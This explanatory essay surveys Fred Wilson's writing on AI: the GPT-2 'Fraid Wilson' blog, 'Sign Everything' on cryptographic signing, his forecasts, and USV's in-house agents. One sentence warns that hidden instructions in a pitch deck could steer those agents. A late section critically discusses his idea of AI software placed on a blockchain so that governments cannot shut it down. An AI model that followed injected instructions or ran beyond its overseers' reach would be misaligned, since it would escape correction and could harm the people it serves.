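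His case for web3 soon got a practical test. In September 2025 Armstrong and DeRamus announced in *Bringing the best of Mirror to Paragraph* that Paragraph would close Mirror, move every writer's posts and subscribers across automatically, and redirect visitors from the old addresses. The writing survived, as Wilson had promised, although the company spared writers any trouble by making the transfer itself. But the company still decided which features to keep. Readers could no longer buy Mirror posts as tokens, and one writer protested that these tokens were how people joined his group.

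### The two AIVCs

The most ambitious projects built from AVC were machines that imitated Wilson, and they needed only the ordinary website. He wrote about two of them in posts both titled "AIVC".

The first imitation dates from December 2019, when Wilson wrote about a friend named Fraser who had trained an AI model on AVC posts and had it write a blog of its own. Fraser explained his method in the comments under AVC's *AIVC* (2019). He copied a decade of posts from the site and used them to train OpenAI's language model GPT-2 for ten hours on an advanced graphics chip. GPT-2 had already learned to predict the next word from a lot of other text, and the extra training shifted its predictions towards the words Wilson tends to use. The model could then write a post by adding one likely word after another. Fraser was not an engineer, and his own work took only a few hours.

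The machine-written blog was called "Fraid Wilson", and readers were mostly amused. Will Luttrell noticed that it had picked up Wilson's short, declarative sentences and wondered whether such a style is easier to copy than others. Emily Steed thought it matched the pattern of his writing fairly well but contained no ideas. Another reader was surprised that an AI made typos, though the model was trained on AVC, which has many of them. Wilson found it "kind of amazing" that a machine could learn to write like a particular person, but he didn't think he would be out of a job anytime soon.

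In the second episode, in 2023, a company told Wilson it had trained a large language model on all 9,059 of his posts, and offered him a chatbot called "ask Fred". He turned the offer down. His post about the offer does not name the company or describe its method.

Wilson had no objection to the training itself. He had put AVC under a Creative Commons licence at the start, which lets others reuse the posts, and he asked only for attribution and a link to the original. He did not discuss how a chatbot would meet that condition. A language model's answer may draw on hundreds of posts at once, and the model usually keeps no record of which ones.

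Wilson objected to the idea that the chatbot could stand in for him, writing that "an AI is not me." He had written down much of what was in his brain, but not all of it, and he didn't think an AI had his humanity, ego, empathy, love or hate. He allowed that this might change someday but thought it was a long way off, and that until then people who wanted to ask him something would have to approach him.

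This is a stronger argument than his 2019 joke, which relied on the machine writing badly. A chatbot trained on AVC might write good advice and still lack whatever Wilson had kept off the blog. In January 2023, for example, a founder with money in Silicon Valley Bank could not have learned from it that USV was worried about the bank. The part about love and hate matters less to someone with a routine question about employee shares. AVC answers such questions well, and a chatbot could probably find the answer faster.

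Wilson's own firm seems to have accepted that more modest use. By October 2024 USV had built the Librarian, a chatbot trained on everything the firm had published, which USV's Matt Cynamon described in Every's *Transcript of ‘How Union Square Ventures Built an AI Brain’* (2024). USV's website carries many of Wilson's posts, so the Librarian was probably trained on them too, but it answers under its own name.

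## How artificial intelligence entered his writing

Wilson's early comments on AI were about business. At the end of 2019, he wrote in an AVC post reviewing the decade that every technology company, large or small, now had to use machine learning, in which a computer finds patterns in data instead of following a programmer's rules. He thought this mostly benefited Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which rent out the computing power. He also blamed automation for stagnant pay among lower- and middle-income people in rich countries, and expected the trend to accelerate.

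OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within about a week Wilson published his fullest argument about AI, in AVC's *Sign Everything*. The post mentions ChatGPT and appears in AVC's *Posts from 2022* (2022) just before one written in the first week of December, so it almost certainly dates from the first days of that month. He called the past year's advances in AI "mind-boggling". His forecast for 2023, written a few weeks later, did not mention ChatGPT, so he had noticed it but underestimated how quickly the public would adopt it.

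### "Sign Everything"

Wilson's argument starts with a dinner where a founder told him that ChatGPT had effectively ended the essay as a way to assess students. He reasoned that AI could imitate voices and faces as well as prose, and he was certain it could produce a podcast of him saying something he would never say. If people can't tell such a fake from the real thing, they need another way to check that a statement came from the person named. Wilson therefore argued that people should cryptographically sign everything they publish.

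To sign a post, software first calculates a number, called a fingerprint, from every character in the text. It then combines the fingerprint with the author's secret key to produce the signature. A reader's software recalculates the fingerprint and checks it against the signature using the matching public key.

RSA, an older method than the one most web3 wallets use, shows the idea with small numbers. Suppose the fingerprint is 4 and the secret key is 7. The author multiplies seven 4s together to get 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. The reader, who knows the number 33 and the public key, 3, multiplies three 16s together to get 4,096 and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the fingerprint. If someone had altered the post so that its fingerprint became 5, the signature would still give 4 and the check would fail. Real keys are so large that nobody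 can feasibly work out the secret one from the public one.

Wilson was right about the fakes. Newcomer's podcast episode *2026 Predictions* (2026) describes a viral post by a supposed insider at a food delivery company. When the journalist Casey Newton asked for evidence, the person sent a report that was also fake. But a signature would not have exposed the hoax, because the person was anonymous and could have signed the report with a new key.

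A signature proves only that someone used a particular key. Wilson could sign an essay that ChatGPT wrote, and an AI agent with a key of its own could sign whatever it produced. A signature also doesn't prove that the signer understood what he was signing. In 2023, a thief took part of Wilson's digital art collection using valid signatures that Wilson had given on fraudulent requests. The requests looked just like those of a Coinbase promotion he had been enjoying all August.

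The argument also works only if readers distrust whatever is unsigned. *If I did not sign it I did not say it*, a blog post on the same theme, accepts this and predicts that people will stop trusting content its author hasn't signed. That would help Wilson disown a fake podcast, but it would also help a politician disown a genuine recording that somebody else made and the politician never signed. The post expects that cameras will one day sign their own pictures, which would help, although a camera can also film a screen showing a fake.

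Signing content does not require a blockchain. The padlock in a web browser already relies on signatures to show that a page comes from the site in the address bar, and a newspaper could sign its articles and publish its public key on its website. *The Present Should Be Signed* argues for building signatures into ordinary software so that users hardly notice them.

Byrne (2023), a lawyer who writes about cryptocurrency, gives the best reply. He grants that the cryptography normally works without a blockchain, but argues that a blockchain conveniently combines it with a shared record of who is who and a means of payment. For example, a charge of a fraction of a cent per email would cost an ordinary person almost nothing but a spammer a great deal. A shared record could also outlast the newspaper's website and the key printed on it.

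This is a good case for using blockchains in some places. Wilson went further and predicted that web3 would be "the human place" once machines had corrupted the traditional ones, but machines can open wallets too. Equilibrium, which develops blockchain technology, also expects people to care less over time about whether a human or a machine made something.

Wilson had a financial interest in this conclusion. He sat on Coinbase's board and owned its shares, and USV's *Powerful Pockets of Internet* (2024) describes Mirror, where he signed his posts, as one of the firm's companies. "Sign Everything" mentions neither connection. It appeared just after the exchange FTX collapsed, in a year when web3 assets had lost 70 to 90% of their value. Wilson and Katie Haun, another Coinbase director, had already published a defence of web3 against the view that it was only speculation. Signing blog posts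 gave people a reason other than trading to own a wallet.

### Native applications, artists and schools

As an investor, Wilson also wanted to know which products AI would make possible for the first time. In February 2023, in *What Does “Native” Mean*, he proposed a way to look for these native applications. He took it from a 2009 post by Wenger, who had listed the new basic capabilities of smartphones (location, proximity, touch, and audio and video input) and expected native applications to combine them. A ride-hailing app, for instance, uses location to match a passenger with a nearby driver and lets both follow the journey, which a taxi company's website on a desktop computer could not do. Wilson recommended making the same kind of list for AI, for web3 and for the two together.

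Wilson did not make the list himself. It is harder to make for AI because developers often learn what a language model can do only after training it, whereas a phone's sensors are listed on its specification sheet. Nick Grossman suggests one candidate in USV's *AI + Crypto* (2023), where he writes that language models have turned human language into a programming language. Wilson's question got his colleagues thinking, and one follow-up, which appears with *AI + Crypto*, proposed treating hallucinations, the false statements that models make up, as a feature.

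Wilson started coding again in early 2023, and when he didn't understand some commands in jQuery, a library for building web pages, he used ChatGPT to explain the code line by line. He conceded that machines might replace programmers, but preferred to stress that AI was giving many people things that had been too expensive for them and making coding much easier for people who weren't good at it.

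Wilson was more confident in his post on AI art, also from 2023. He thought AI was more likely to help artists make art than to replace them, and compared it to a paintbrush, a camera or a kiln. His examples include Ian Cheng, whose simulations keep changing, and Claire Silver, who trained an image model on memories of an imaginary world. Wilson had just bought one of Silver's works from a collection shown by Bright Moments, a USV company. These artists chose to use AI and found collectors for the results, so their success is little guide to the prospects of an illustrator whose clients can now generate a picture for free. Wilson's own comments on automation in 2019 suggest that those prospects are less hopeful.

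When New York City's schools banned ChatGPT from their networks, Wilson argued that they should instead have students compete to write the best essay with it. His father had told him how teachers once defended the slide rule against the calculator, and Wilson expected schools to accept AI in the same way. The comparison is limited because students can use a chatbot to skip the thinking an essay is meant to develop, while a calculator lets them skip only the arithmetic.

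### AI and web3 as complements

Wilson called AI and web3 "two sides of the same coin" in "Sign Everything". A year later, in his forecast for 2024 in AVC's *Posts from VC & Technology*, he repeated the phrase and added that AI would make web3 usable for ordinary people and that web3 would help people trust AI.

The first half is plausible, because an AI assistant could explain in plain English what a transaction does before the user signs it, which might have saved Wilson's collection. The second half is weaker, because a signed record can show which company's model produced an answer and that nobody has changed it since, but not whether the answer is correct.

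AI has also depended on web3 much less than the reverse. ChatGPT passed 300 million weekly users in 2024, according to Platformer's *15 predictions for 2025*, and none of them needed a crypto wallet to use it. Wilson wrote that web3 still needed a "ChatGPT moment". He expected mainstream applications built on blockchains to start appearing in 2024, but in his list for 2026 he was still waiting for better products to hide the blockchains from users.

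### The forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Wilson's lists of forecasts for 2025 and 2026 are specific enough to check. In *Gazing Into the Crystal Ball*, Newcomer and Renbarger (2025) reported five of his forecasts for 2025 and weren't sure how many he meant seriously. Their doubts were reasonable, since he predicted that Dyson would sell millions of housekeeping robots named Judy and that New Yorkers could take an air taxi instead of the L train. The other three forecasts were serious enough to score, and he seems to have got them all wrong.

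Wilson predicted that Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, would carry more passengers than Uber in San Francisco and Los Angeles by the end of 2025. Digital Native's *25 predictions for 2025* credited him with the idea and agreed about San Francisco. Waymo had grown very fast there, reaching 22% of rides by November 2024 against Uber's 55%, according to a machine-generated summary of the *All-In* podcast on TubeGraph. *Grading Our 2025 Predictions* later judged that Waymo had passed Lyft in the Bay Area but probably not Uber, though it lacked the latest figures. Wilson's forecast covered both cities, so it was wrong if Waymo did not pass Uber in San Francisco.

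Wilson also expected an animated feature made by AI to receive an Oscar nomination. Digital Native's *25 predictions for 2025 part ii* called this "a tad too soon" and suggested that Pixar might release a short AI film instead. None of the animated features nominated in January 2026 was made by AI.

His remaining forecast, that Apple and Google would use their market power to overtake ChatGPT in consumer prompts, is harder to score because the companies don't publish comparable counts. The result also depends on whether searches that Google answers with an AI summary count as prompts. If only chatbots count, he was probably wrong, especially about Apple, which postponed its improved Siri assistant until 2026. He was right that Google would become a stronger competitor. Tunguz praises Google's Gemini 3 models in *Grading 2025 predictions*, but better models don't show that people sent Google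 more prompts.

Wilson predicted for 2026 that an AI-generated song would be among the Song of the Year nominees for the 2027 Grammys. The hosts of Newcomer agreed with the idea but thought the Grammys were the wrong test of it, because awards bodies are conservative and AI songs had already reached the charts. Since 2023 the Recording Academy's rules have excluded any work without human authorship, so a song made entirely by a machine could not be nominated. A song written partly by AI could be, but people would then argue over whether it counted as AI-generated.

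He also expected a company other than Meta to achieve "product-market fit" in 2026 with smart glasses, an obvious device for AI assistants. The term means that a product meets a real demand, but one host noted that it leaves a lot of room for interpretation. The hosts also called Wilson's forecasts "sometimes self interested", which fairly describes his hopes for crypto. But they found them much more specific than most venture investors' predictions, which makes his mistakes easy to identify.

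### Cheaper startups and USV's agents

AI also affects Wilson's business, because founders can build companies with less of the money he supplies. In a 2025 post that appears with his *USV's Slow Hunch*, he discussed the investor Yoni Rechtman's argument that funds had grown too large and were pushing too much money into companies just as AI made them cheaper to start. Wilson wrote that investors offered every breakout company in USV's portfolio ten times the money it needed, and that most accepted.

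Founders who raise more than their company needs can end up with a smaller share of it, even at a higher valuation. A company that needs $2 million and raises it at a pre-money valuation of $18 million sells 10% of itself. If it instead raises $20 million at a pre-money valuation of $60 million, it sells 25% and has $18 million it didn't need and may waste. Wilson hoped that more founders would opt out and grow on their own revenue, and that this might even become fashionable.

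The next year USV raised its $900 million in new funds. The two positions are compatible because USV has moved into more expensive fields such as robotics, but a founder could reasonably cite the 2025 post when negotiating with Wilson.

On 26 March 2026 Wilson published *A Couple Of AI Things*, a post about the AI agents USV had built for itself and about Wenger's model of an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can.

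USV's agents began as a way to fix the company pages in its shared notes, which were often empty or out of date when the team discussed a company in a meeting. According to USV, an agent called Sally now reads the transcript of each meeting, records every mention of a company or person in a database, and emails a summary to the team. Other agents do the same with emails and calendars, so the pages fill in automatically. Another agent, Arthur, researches possible investments and joins email discussions when someone writes its name. It once made a couple of errors about a company, and the team corrected it in the same email thread. The Librarian, formerly a chatbot, now drafts tweets from ideas in team meetings and learns from people's edits.

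Every Friday Arthur also reviews which companies have moved forward or dropped out, to improve its sense of "USV Taste". Arthur could learn the firm's blind spots this way, along with its judgement. An agent trained on the partners' reactions in February 2009 would have learned to doubt Airbnb. Arthur tracks what becomes of companies that USV turned down, which should help, but those outcomes can take years to become clear.

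In a later announcement, USV wrote that agents had "roughly doubled" the size of its team. This figure counts agents as team members and doesn't measure how much more work gets done. The announcement was also promotional, since USV had just co-led a $20 million investment in Tasklet, the company whose software runs the agents. In *Agents at Work*, an outside reader, jasonp, called USV's account "a great blueprint" and found Tasklet easier to set up than two alternatives, but warned of the security risk in giving AI tools access to a person's accounts. The risk is real for a venture firm because its agents read pitch decks from strangers, and someone could hide instructions in a deck in the hope that an agent will follow them.

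USV's *Modeling The AGI Economy* (2026) starts from the pessimists' fear that wealth will become extremely concentrated and leave many people with no meaningful economic role. Donnelly, a blogger who summarised the post, writes that Wenger modelled several scenarios. The model and its conclusions are Wenger's. Wilson's clearest statement on the subject is still his 2019 remark that automation had held down pay and would continue to.

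### Regulation, open models and safety

Wilson expects governments to regulate AI but has written little about what the rules should be. In his forecast for 2024, he predicted years of lawsuits and regulation before anyone knew the right business model for AI, but he expected investment to continue. Companies had trained models on his 9,000 posts, and he asked whether he was owed a share of OpenAI's revenue, which he put at more than $1.5 billion for 2023. He didn't answer the question, though in his post about the "ask Fred" chatbot he had wanted only attribution and a link.

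Wilson was enthusiastic about open-source models, which anyone can download and run, and wrote that in many cases they could outperform closed ones. In January 2024 they did so on some narrow tasks, but OpenAI's closed GPT-4 was ahead on most general tests. The same month he praised Empire AI, a computing centre for universities in New York State. The state was contributing $275 million, and universities and donors more than $125 million. He argued that advanced AI research "should not be limited to large tech companies", his most definite position on AI policy.

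In his June 2023 post "Software That You Can't Shut Down", Wilson imagined an AI that was better than humans at teaching children to read. In his scenario, the government banned it to protect human teachers. He wrote that if the AI ran on a fully decentralised blockchain, it would keep working as long as someone maintained the network. He compared the ban to past bans on alcohol, sex between people who love each other and books about racism.

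Running a large language model this way was not practical in 2023. Computers on a blockchain typically check one another's calculations by repeating them, which would be far too expensive for a model that performs billions of calculations for every word. The model would have had to run on ordinary servers, which a government can seize. The bigger problem is that Wilson's only examples were bans that most of his readers would oppose. The same design would protect an AI that helped criminals or gave children dangerous advice, and he did not say how anyone would stop it.

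None of the ten posts he filed under machine learning on AVC.com between December 2019 and January 2024 discusses whether people might lose control of advanced AI or whether companies should slow its development. His 2023 promise to "double down" when regulators wanted to shut something down was about web3, so it is not evidence of his views on either question.
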